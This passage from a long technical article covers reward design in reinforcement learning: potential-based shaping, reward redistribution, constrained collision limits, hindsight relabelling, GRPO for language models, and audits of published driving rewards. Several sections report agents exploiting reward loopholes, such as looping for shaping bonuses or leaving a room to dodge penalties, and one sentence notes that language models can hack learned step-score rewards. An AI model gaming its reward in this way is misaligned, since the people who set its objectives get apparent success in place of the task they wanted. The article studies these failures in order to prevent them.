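With the plain bonus, the crashing car keeps its 5 points and scores higher than the parked car unless C is more than 5. With the potential-based bonus, the crashing car also collects 5 points on the way, but it loses those points in the collision, when its potential drops from 5 to 0. The three totals are then in the right order for any positive C.

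This depends entirely on the final potential, which the original theorem did not adequately address. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 100 points and the other worth nothing. If the worthless ending has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, then at a γ of 0.99 the agent receives 990 points for the worthless ending and about 110 for the good one. Leaving out the bonus on the last step, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not solve the problem, because the crashing car would keep the 5 points it had already collected. The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit. Otherwise a car could stop at the 5 km mark, wait for the clock to run out and keep its points.

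The discount factor in the formula is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose γ is 0.99 but the designer omits it and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 2 points per kilometre. A car just short of its destination would lose about 20 points of potential on arrival and gain only 10, so it would do best to wait there forever. With the correct formula, a waiting car loses about 0.2 points per step, for a discounted total of about 20, and arriving again scores 10 points more than waiting.

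Shaping that satisfies the theorem also leaves any mistakes in the true reward uncorrected. If C is 30, a car whose only alternative is to stay at home should set off whenever its chance of crashing is below 25 per cent, with or without shaping. C would have to be 9,990 to lower that threshold to one in 1,000. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both returns.

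### The same optimum, but not the same learning

Shaping that preserves the optimal policy does not necessarily speed up learning. The discounted bonuses from any state s onwards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so an agent that judged every decision by the complete return would gain little from them beyond a baseline that reduces noise. Shaping can help more in practice because most algorithms rely heavily on nearby rewards and on value estimates that are wrong at first.

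Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state. The paper compares two agents. One receives the shaping bonus in addition to the true reward. The other receives only the true reward, but its initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, so their estimates for every action in state s always differ by Φ(s). The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between an agent's estimates for the actions in a state, so the two agents behave identically.

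Shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to supplying a first guess at the values, and a bad guess takes time to unlearn. Wiewiora warned that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially, because when an action falls short of its estimate, the agent lowers that estimate and tries another action that now looks better.

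PPO has no such table, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a similar result for it. If the critic's predictions shift by exactly −Φ, the estimated advantages are the same as without shaping. The bonus therefore matters mainly until the critic learns that shift. The advantages match only approximately if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs did.

The best potential would be the true value of each state under the optimal policy. The best action would then always have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values in advance, but the potential should approximate them. Kilometres covered is a poor approximation when a car approaches a stationary lorry too fast, because it keeps rising until the impact, while the true value drops sharply once the car can no longer stop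 in time. A designer could subtract from the potential a term that grows as the gap shrinks below the stopping distance, and shaping would still leave the optimal policy unchanged.

A potential based on kilometres covered also doesn't help the car choose the right lane before a junction, because the potential is the same in both lanes. A better potential might include how many of the required lane changes the car has made. Ng and colleagues tried something similar in a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order. As Klassen describes, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected.

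### When crashing earns an immediate bonus

Adding a constant to the potential leaves the optimal policy alone but can greatly change the individual rewards. Suppose the designer of the 10 km trip uses minus the kilometres remaining instead of the kilometres covered. The two potentials differ by exactly 10 everywhere except at the end, where both are zero. With a γ of 0.99, a car at the 5 km mark then receives, before any true reward:

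| Next step | Φ = kilometres covered | Φ = −kilometres remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −0.050 | +0.050 |
| Drive one metre | −0.049 | +0.051 |
| Crash | −5 | +5 |

With the second potential, crashing earns 5 points at once. Standing still forever earns 0.05 points per step, which also adds up to a discounted total of 5, so the collision penalty C still makes crashing the worse choice. But until the agent's critic has learned this, crashing appears to be worth 5 − C points and standing still 0.05. The first potential avoids this problem but weakens the signal for reaching the destination, because on arrival the car loses nearly all of the 10 points it earns.

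Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such effects with PPO in 160 training runs on two small grid tasks, fixing the measures and statistical tests in advance. In one task, the agent could see only nearby squares and had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The potentials were negative distances to the goal, so stepping into lava halfway to the goal earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

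With the straight-line distance as the potential, the agent stepped into lava more than twice as often early in training and learned no faster than with the sparse reward alone. Using the length of the shortest path round the obstacles instead raised the area under the learning curve by 0.27 to 0.39 over both the sparse reward and the straight-line potential. Both potentials had the same guarantee, so the difference came from how well each described the route.

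The researchers also tried a bonus for progress with no penalty for moving back, and none of the 20 runs with it learned the task. Like the bicycle agent that rode in circles, the agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth about 2 points in discounted reward, while reaching the goal earned at most 1.

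Good potentials sometimes failed too. In the other task, which had a wall instead of lava, some agents with the smaller field of view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected the small bonus for standing still, but shifting the potential to remove that bonus did not fix the problem. The grids are tiny, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the gains would be in traffic. They are better evidence about the failures, because a method that can fail in a 9 × 9 grid might also fail in a car and needs to be checked there.

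Large language models have made shaping rewards much quicker to write, but the results are not necessarily safe. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The paper warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which outcome scores best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses the potential-based form but cautions that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

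### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on what the agent has learned so far. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, and some researchers thought that the potential would have to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The optimal policy stays the same as long as each bonus uses the potentials that applied when the agent visited the two states:

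F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival. Suppose a car reaches the 5 km mark when its potential is 5, and an update then raises the potential of that spot to 7. If the next spot has a potential of 7.1, the correct bonus without discounting is 7.1 − 5, or 2.1. A program that recalculated the old potential would pay only 0.1. The 5 points paid earlier would no longer match the 7 now deducted, and the car would finish the trip 2 points short for no fault in its driving.

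A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of initial values, because those values cannot account for later updates. It can help or hinder exploration throughout training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential built with the help of models that interpret images and text. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that a 2025 study by Adamczyk and others used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and hurt in others. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of such methods and lists as an unsolved problem the link between how fast the reward adapts and how stable the learner remains.

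### Moving the reward instead of adding to it

Potential-based shaping keeps the original late reward, whereas *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with earlier rewards that add up to the same total. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, processes a finished episode and predicts the final return at every step. Each decision then receives the change in the prediction as its reward.

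Suppose arrival is worth 10 and a collision −30. Early in a drive the network predicts 9. When the car fails to brake for a stationary lorry, the prediction falls to −20, and the collision then gives the actual outcome, −30. If each reward is the change from the previous value, the rewards are 9 at the start, −29 for the failure to brake and −10 at the impact. They again add up to −30, but most of the penalty now comes when the car fails to brake, the mistake that caused the collision.

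A correction at the end of each episode accounts for any remaining prediction error, so the episode keeps its original total reward. The method assumes no discounting, and under that assumption the optimal policies stay the same even if the network predicts badly. If the predictions are perfect, no delayed reward remains, and the agent can evaluate an action by averaging its immediate rewards.

In one test, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while every other choice earned 50 points immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this much faster than several versions of potential-based shaping, and in related tests its lead grew as the delay got longer. Results were more modest on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 and raised final scores in 29, while plain PPO did better in the others.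 The gains were largest in a few games with long delays, such as Bowling.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network takes time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can produce misleading rewards. In the Atari tests, it processed chunks of only 500 frames. The guarantee about optimal policies doesn't ensure that the agent finds one. The network needs examples of both good and bad outcomes to distinguish them, so redistribution helps with credit assignment but doesn't help the agent find its first success. The researchers added a separate exploration strategy for that and suggested human demonstrations as an alternative.

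Later methods redistribute the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that divides the return equally among all the steps. If a car crashed at decision 5,000, this method would give the failure to brake the same tiny share of the penalty as pulling away from the kerb. Only a comparison across many drives could show which of the two caused the crash.

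Reward redistribution removes little delay when a collision follows its cause by three seconds, but it can help more when a car is in the wrong lane two kilometres before a junction.

### Capping the collision rate

None of these methods helps to choose C. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids the choice by searching for the policy with the highest return among those whose collision rate stays below a limit d. It may be easier to agree on "at most one collision in 1,000 trips" than on how many points to deduct for a collision.

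*CRLLK* (2025) applies this idea to keeping a car in its lane. The agent incurs a collision cost of 1 when it hits an obstacle or boundary, in addition to a separate cost for leaving its lane. If a collision ends the trip, the average collision cost per trip is simply the probability of a collision. The usual method then maximises

return − λ × (collision rate − d)

where the multiplier λ takes the place of C. After each round of training, the program adjusts it:

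λ ← max(0, λ + η × (collision rate − d))

with η setting the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent crashes too often and falls once it meets the limit. In simulation and in real-world tests, the system in *CRLLK* travelled further than conventional approaches, with fewer lane deviations and collisions.

The result may still surprise the designer, because it can include some risky driving. Suppose the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips. Fast driving earns an average of one point more per trip than careful driving, but it causes a crash on one trip in 100 rather than one in 2,000. Careful driving scores higher only when the crash penalty λ exceeds about 105. Below that level the agent drives fast and the penalty rises, while above it the agent drives carefully and the penalty falls. The solution to the constrained problem is to drive fast on about 5 per cent of trips, which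 brings the crash rate up to the limit.

An average limit permits this kind of trade, and it also lets a car be reckless at one junction if it is careful elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one of several attempts to enforce safety in each state instead, often with a network that learns a separate multiplier for every state. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for cars, a multiplier of zero means the state is safe, a finite one means it is on the edge of safety, and one above a set threshold means the constraint cannot hold there. But a network that learns these multipliers, like a critic, can be wrong about rare states.

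A designer who sets a limit of zero collisions still has to choose a penalty. The collision rate can't go below zero, so the multiplier that sets the penalty can never decrease. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a target of zero and caps the multiplier. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, it is a fixed penalty that the designer chose.

Rare collisions also make the adjustments noisy. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 trips on average, about 37 per cent of batches of 1,000 trips contain no crash, and the program lowers the penalty after each of those batches. The collision signal also arrives as late as before, so credit assignment is no easier. Many algorithms use a second critic to predict future collision costs, often with discounting. With a γ of 0.99, a crash a minute ahead hardly counts, and a limit on the discounted cost is no longer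 a limit on the probability of crashing during the trip.

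## Surveys and experiments outside driving

Theory suggests that delayed rewards hinder learning less than rare ones, and that a good starting policy helps with both. Experience in games, robotics and language models is broadly consistent with this, but it also reveals obstacles that the theorems don't cover, such as faulty sensors, the cost of each attempt, and the need for someone to reset the objects between attempts.

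### What practitioners warned about

When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan (2018) told them it could not, and estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that this answer was right at least 70 per cent of the time. A leading Atari program at the time needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level at games that people pick up in minutes. Training was also unreliable. On a simulated pendulum, a tiny problem with immediate, informative rewards, three of ten runs failed, although the ten runs differed only in their random seed.

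Irpan also looked for properties that the successes shared. None was necessary, but learning was easier when experience was almost unlimited, when researchers had simplified the problem, when the agent could play against itself, and when the reward was clear and hard to game. If designers had to shape the reward, it helped to give it often and soon after the action.

In one success on the list, the reward came only at the end. A program designed neural networks and received the accuracy of each finished network as its reward. It found an excellent design after 12,800 attempts. Although the reward came late, it was graded, so a choice that raised accuracy from 70 to 71 per cent still increased the reward.

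In one of Irpan's anecdotes, an agent had to cross a room. The episode ended without a penalty if the agent walked out of bounds, while staying inside brought frequent penalties and almost no reward. The agent learned to leave immediately because a score of zero was higher than it was likely to get by staying.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles, and delayed reward is only part of one of them. The others include learning from few attempts or from old logs, respecting safety limits, coping with hidden information, and balancing several objectives. They also note that many real systems have no good simulator, so the agent must explore on the real system, where mistakes have consequences. Safety violations are also likely to be very rare in the logs.

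In a larger follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested most of these obstacles one at a time. They trained two leading algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 30,000 episodes per run. Both algorithms tolerated late rewards better than late actions or observations. On most tasks, performance fell little until the reward was delayed by about 100 steps. The exception was a humanoid with 21 controls, where it is harder to tell which action earned the reward.

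The difference may arise because a late observation handicaps the finished policy as well as its training. A late reward makes learning harder, but the finished policy no longer needs the reward and can act on current observations. The agents in these tests still received a reward for every step, so the results provide little evidence about sparse rewards.

The researchers then combined the obstacles. In the "easy" combination, actions and observations were delayed by three steps and rewards by ten, sensors occasionally failed, and there was a little noise. The algorithms had performed well with each of these problems separately. The table gives the average return of one algorithm, D4PG, out of a possible 1,000.

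| Simulated task | No added problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walk on two legs | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walk on four legs | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Walk as a humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The four-legged walker lost the smallest share of its performance, although it has twice as many controls as the two-legged walker and over four times as many observations. It also learned faster. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its stability, since a small error does not make it fall over. Adding dozens of meaningless inputs barely affected final performance. A task's tolerance for error may therefore matter more than the number of inputs and outputs the policy has to handle.

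Learning from fixed logs was harder still. D4PG failed on all four tasks when trained only on recordings from mediocre policies. A method that copies recorded actions only when its critic rates them above average did reasonably well on two of them.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention, but did not study, the further challenge of identifying when a problem suits reinforcement learning. Most later guides assume the reader has already decided to use it. *How to Choose a Reinforcement-Learning Algorithm* (Bongratz, Golkov and colleagues, 2024), for example, helps the reader choose among several dozen algorithms. Two of its recommendations are also relevant to suitability: using a model of the environment if one exists, and learning from an expert if one is available, because an expert is likely to make training faster and more stable.

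### Where robots have learned

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published work from Level 0, tested only in simulation, to Level 5, deployed in commercial products. Four-legged walking was among the most mature uses. Three companies, including Boston Dynamics, had reported using deep reinforcement learning in their robots' controllers. In 2018, Irpan had cited Boston Dynamics as a company that people wrongly believed was using it.

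Engineers mostly trained the successful walking robots in the same way. They trained the policy in simulation with a dense, carefully shaped reward, usually using PPO. They varied friction, weights and terrain so that the policy would not depend on the details of the simulator. Often they first trained a privileged teacher policy with access to the exact terrain, then distilled it into a student policy that used realistic sensors. The robot then walked in the real world without further training. Two-legged robots lagged behind, partly because they fall more easily and cost more.

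Sparse rewards, such as one given only when the robot lifts an object, worked well for grasping. Many systems treat the whole grasp as a single decision, and some of these learned from thousands or millions of attempts. Moving arbitrary objects to arbitrary places was much less successful, because designers cannot list all the objects and tasks in advance and so cannot simulate them.

Most of the successes involved short tasks, such as walking at a given speed or turning an object in the hand. Tang and colleagues call long tasks a fundamental challenge and see promise in learning separate skills and then combining them. They found few successes where robots had to work physically with people, since realistic practice with people is expensive and people are hard to simulate. They also found few real-world successes in urban driving.

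Since then, researchers have trained robots on longer tasks in the real world. The newer systems usually start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Because the model has already learned from demonstrations, it succeeds some of the time before reinforcement learning begins.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to train one policy on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and packing shoes. The reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The longer tasks took three to five minutes, or 5,400 to 9,000 control steps at 30 per second.

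The researchers used several methods to cope with the delay. The policy chose short sequences of movements rather than single ones, which reduced the number of decisions. A critic first learned from recordings of successes, failures and deliberate exploration of mistakes. For the long tasks, each critic update spanned ten sequences, so that information about success reached earlier decisions faster. The robots then practised for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total, and people intervened when necessary.

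On the four long tasks, the final policy scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for imitating demonstrations alone and 0.73 for a method that also copied the successes and corrections from practice. These scores include credit for individual steps, so they are not rates of complete success. If a task had seven steps and each succeeded independently 91 per cent of the time, the robot would complete the whole task about half the time.

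The reward in *π*0.6* (2025), a system that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, also depends on speed. The robot loses one point per step until it succeeds, and a large extra penalty C if it fails. The size of C matters for the same reason as the size of the collision penalty on the 10 km trip. At 50 steps per second, a robot that succeeds after five minutes loses 15,000 points. If C were only 1,000, a robot that failed immediately would score far better. The critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the policy learns which recorded actions did better than a set threshold.

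*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a simpler way to learn from success and failure, used on up to 96 robots. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, but the label does not indicate when a failed attempt went wrong. The program takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end of a failed attempt and searches the successful attempts for similar situations. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those situations. This is closer to imitation than to standard reinforcement learning because it uses no critic or numerical return. It works best if the mistake happened within those three seconds.

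Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent over 120 trials. The higher figure represents two failures, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.2 and 6 per cent. A factory might accept that much uncertainty, but it would be far too large for a car's collision rate.

### Conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in these accounts.

- Attempts are cheap and easy to reset. In a robot system that Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tested, people had to restore the scene only 30 times in 456 attempts.
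- Someone can measure the outcome. Lifting an object is easy to check, while "drive considerately" is not.
- If training happens in simulation, the simulator is close enough to reality. Walking robots can tolerate some error because engineers vary the simulated conditions.
- Failures during training do little harm. A simulated robot can fall a million times.
- The agent has some early success to learn from, whether by chance, through a helpful reward or by imitating an expert.

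One favorable condition can make up for the lack of another. The shoe-packing robots had sparse rewards and no simulator, but they started with a capable policy and their failures did little harm. Walking robots start with no useful policy, but they get almost unlimited practice and a reward at every step.

The conditions are hardest to meet when people are part of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, identifies two central problems. There is often too little exploratory data for the system to learn from each person alone during use, and circumstances change enough that designers may have to rebuild the system. In robotics, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) criticises recent methods for needing frequent human intervention or large pretrained models, and for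 being tested mostly on tabletop tasks.

### Learning from a failed attempt

If a task gives a reward only on completion and the agent never completes it, the designer needs another way to produce successes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced a method that treats a failure at one goal as a success at another.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B. The policy takes the goal as one of its inputs, and it receives −1 at every step until the puck reaches the goal. The method then works as follows:

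1. The program stores the attempt with its original goal, A, for which every reward is −1.
2. It makes copies of the recorded steps and replaces A with a position that the puck actually reached later, such as B.
3. It recalculates the rewards for the new goal. The step at which the puck reaches B now earns 0 instead of −1.
4. The agent learns from the originals and the copies. As it learns to reach more places, it gradually becomes able to reach A.

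The researchers first tested relabelling on a row of switches that the agent had to set to a given pattern by flipping one at a time. The standard algorithm managed up to 13 switches. With relabelling it managed 50, which allow about 10¹⁵ patterns. They then tried three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing an object. The agent learned all three with relabelling and none without it. Surprisingly, when the researchers tried rewards based on distance to the goal instead, the agent learned none of the tasks, even with relabelling.

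Relabelling works only if the task has goals that the program can swap and the agent can learn something about the real goal from its failures. A robot that pushes the puck to point B learns how to push, but one that crashes learns mainly how to reach the place where it crashed. Relabelling can also mislead the agent if the puck reached B by bouncing off something unpredictable, because the copy presents those pushes as a reliable way to get there.

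### Starting near the end

Another way to produce successes is to start the agent close to the goal. In the picking task, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the training attempts with the object already in the robot's hand.

Salimans and Chen (2018) applied the idea in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which a player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any points. The researchers recorded one human game and began training the agent from a point near its end. Whenever the agent matched or beat the score the human had earned from that point on in about a fifth of its attempts, they moved the starting point slightly earlier. Eventually the agent could play from the beginning, and it scored 74,500 points.

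The task with 20 two-way choices shows why this helps. A random agent needs about a million attempts if it starts from the beginning, but only about two if it starts at the last choice. Once it has learned that choice, it can start one choice earlier and again needs about two attempts. Working backwards through all 20 choices takes about 40 attempts, if the agent remembers what it has learned.

This method requires returning to any point in a demonstration. That is easy in a simulator that can save its state, but harder with a real robot, where someone may have to arrange half-folded laundry exactly as it was in the demonstration. The agent also does much of its training near one demonstrated route, so it may be unprepared for situations elsewhere.

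### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A curriculum orders training tasks so that the agent can succeed at some of them while still having something to learn. For example, the agent can start near the end of the task. Curricula for walking robots often make the ground rougher as the policy improves.

Florensa and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of starting points. Their program began at the goal and took random actions to find nearby states. It then kept the starting points from which the agent succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and repeated the process from them. The method needs no demonstration, but the designer still has to provide one state in which the task is complete. The agents learned simulated tasks such as turning a key in a lock, which standard methods of the time could not solve.

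Fang and colleagues used a curriculum on a real robot. A model that interprets images and text identified which tasks were possible with the objects on the table and favoured those with low recent success rates. It then judged the results by comparing images from before and after each attempt. Across eight tasks, success rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent. Favouring tasks with low success rates could waste time on one that the robot never completes, so this approach also depends on starting with a capable policy.

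### Language models rewarded for the right answer

Language models provide some of the clearest evidence that rewarding only the final result can work. A model chooses its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time, so an answer may involve thousands of decisions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems this way. A program rewarded the model when its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and also when it used the required format. Nobody scored the reasoning in between. The model's accuracy on a well-known school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

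The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, does not use a critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. The advantage of each answer is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the algorithm also reinforces mistaken steps in correct answers. Over many answers, steps that usually help appear more often in the correct ones.

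If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. The same happens if all 16 are right. The model learns about correctness only from groups with mixed results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Success rate | Groups with mixed results | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
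| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | about 110 |
| 5% | 56% | about 29 |
| 20% | 97% | about 16 |
| 99% | 15% | about 110 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model needs about 60 times as many attempts per useful group as it does at 20 per cent. An attempt that fails exactly as a critic predicted also provides almost no information, so adding a critic would not remove the problem.

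The last rows matter for late failures because a policy that crashes once in 1,000 attempts produces mixed groups as rarely as one that succeeds once in 1,000.

*DAPO* (2025), another system for training language models, discards groups of answers that all get the same result and replaces them with new groups. Several changes to a basic version of GRPO together raised its score on the same competition from 30 to 50 per cent. Replacing groups, the last change added, accounted for 8 of those 20 points. Replacement ensures that every update contains useful comparisons, but the computer still has to generate the discarded answers.

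Robots show a similar benefit from a good starting policy. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), imitation alone gave success rates between 22 and 95 per cent on four real-robot tasks, and reinforcement learning then raised the average from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent, while the task that began at 95 per cent could gain at most five points. None of the tasks started near zero, so the results do not show how well reinforcement learning would have worked from there.

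### Long tasks and scores for individual steps

Language models now also act as agents that use websites, edit software and do other tasks with many steps. Small differences in the reliability of each step greatly change how often an agent completes such tasks. If all 50 steps of a task must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes about 22 per cent of its attempts. At 87 per cent per step, it completes only about 0.1 per cent. Imitation that makes each step slightly more reliable can therefore make a nearly hopeless reinforcement learning problem manageable.

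Scoring each step is one way to get more information from an attempt. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) completes a solution several times from each step and counts how often the final answer is right. A step that leads to six correct answers out of eight scores better than one that leads to two. A model trained to predict these scores then supplied the reward for each step, which raised one language model's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent. Scoring a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 extra completions.

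The DeepSeek researchers tried step scores and decided against them. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and a model that learned to give the scores was vulnerable to reward hacking. A check of the final answer is harder to exploit but provides less information.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids a separate scoring model. In long tasks, several attempts often pass through the same situation, such as the same web page. The method finds these situations and compares the results of the different actions the agent took there, then combines this with the usual comparison between whole attempts. The researchers reported improvements over GRPO of more than 12 per cent on simulated household tasks and more than 9 per cent on an online shopping test. The method helps less when situations seldom repeat exactly, as with camera images.

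A simulator can create such comparisons deliberately. *Z-1* (2026), a system for training robots with GRPO, runs one attempt to a certain point, then branches into several continuations. Any differences in their results must come from what happened after the branch, which narrows the search for the cause. Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the full system raised average success by 13.2 percentage points to 80.6 per cent. It also changed how rewards were calculated and which parts of the network were trained, so branching may account for only part of the gain.

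### Failures that nobody publishes

Almost all the evidence on suitability comes from projects that worked. Irpan noted that researchers get negative results most often but find them much harder to write about. Tang and colleagues focused on work with some real-world success and could judge it only from what the researchers reported. Many papers described a single real-world trial, which a robot that fails half the time has an even chance of passing.

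A survey of successes can show which methods are common among them, but not how often each method works. Suppose 200 teams try dense rewards and 20 succeed, while 20 teams try sparse rewards and 5 succeed. If only the successes are published, 80 per cent of the published projects used dense rewards, although sparse rewards worked for 25 per cent of the teams that tried them and dense rewards for only 10 per cent. Even complete records might be misleading, because teams may choose sparse rewards mainly for tasks where success is easy to find.

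Controlled experiments avoid much of this problem by changing one condition and keeping the task and algorithm the same, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did when they delayed the reward. Such experiments can still mislead if researchers tune one version more carefully than the other or run each version with too few random seeds.

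## Audits of published driving rewards

A designer can test a reward function before training by calculating the reward it gives for a good trip, a bad trip and no trip at all. Knox and colleagues applied this test to published research on driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely. Nine of those ten left out part of the problem's definition, such as the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

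"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks for reward functions. Four can reveal a definite fault: reward shaping with no guarantee that it is safe, a reward that ranks trips differently from the way people do, a tolerance for too much risk, and a loophole that a trained agent exploits. The other four are warning signs: an outcome that the reward leaves out, an outcome that it counts twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

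### Advice mixed with outcomes

Knox and colleagues start from the standard textbook rule that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. The 13 papers that shaped the reward clearly broke this rule, and two more arguably did. Some designers rewarded the agent for overtaking. Others penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or turning the steering wheel. Such guidance is often sound, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

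Outcomes that people care about can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages a car from accelerating, even to escape danger. But people care about the cost of fuel, so they would accept the trade-off if the weights were right. Being in the exact centre of the lane has no such value, so nothing makes up for any time or safety the car gives up to stay there.

Potential-based shaping adds rewards that guide learning without changing the optimal policy. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, but none identified which part of the reward was shaping or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. In one of them, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game and reported that it did not take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

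Designers usually developed rewards by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to the auditors had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. This probably removes the worst loopholes, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Another algorithm, or the same one trained for longer, may exploit a fault that the designer never saw. Tuning the reward this way also biases comparisons between algorithms towards the one used during tuning.

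Language models can now carry out this search. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had one model write reward functions for a racing game from a text description, while another compared the resulting behaviour and people gave feedback. The agents were competitive with a champion-level racing program. Automation reduces the work each trial takes, but someone still has to check which behaviour the chosen function rewards in situations the trials did not include.

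### A crash halfway or a parked car

The auditors next scored their three trips, in which the car arrives, crashes halfway or never leaves the parking space. They could compare these trips under nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher than staying parked.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the original agent in the CARLA simulator. CIRL, by Liang and colleagues, combined imitation and reinforcement learning. Isele and colleagues taught a car to cross an intersection. LeTS-Drive, by Cai and colleagues, drove in crowds.

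| Reward function and assumed route | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Isele and colleagues, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The original CARLA reward gave one point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for total damage to the car. CIRL deducted 100 points for a collision but also rewarded speed. At 60 km/h the car earned 60 points per step, ten times a second, and had 18,000 points by the halfway mark. It then lost 100 points for the crash, plus an assumed 1,000 for a second in the opposite lane. The collision penalty would have to be 170 times as large to reduce the crashing car's score to a parked car's.

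The rewards of Isele and colleagues and of LeTS-Drive were the only two that put the trips in the right order. (The audit prints −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but the published penalty formula and the audit's later results both imply about −2,342.)

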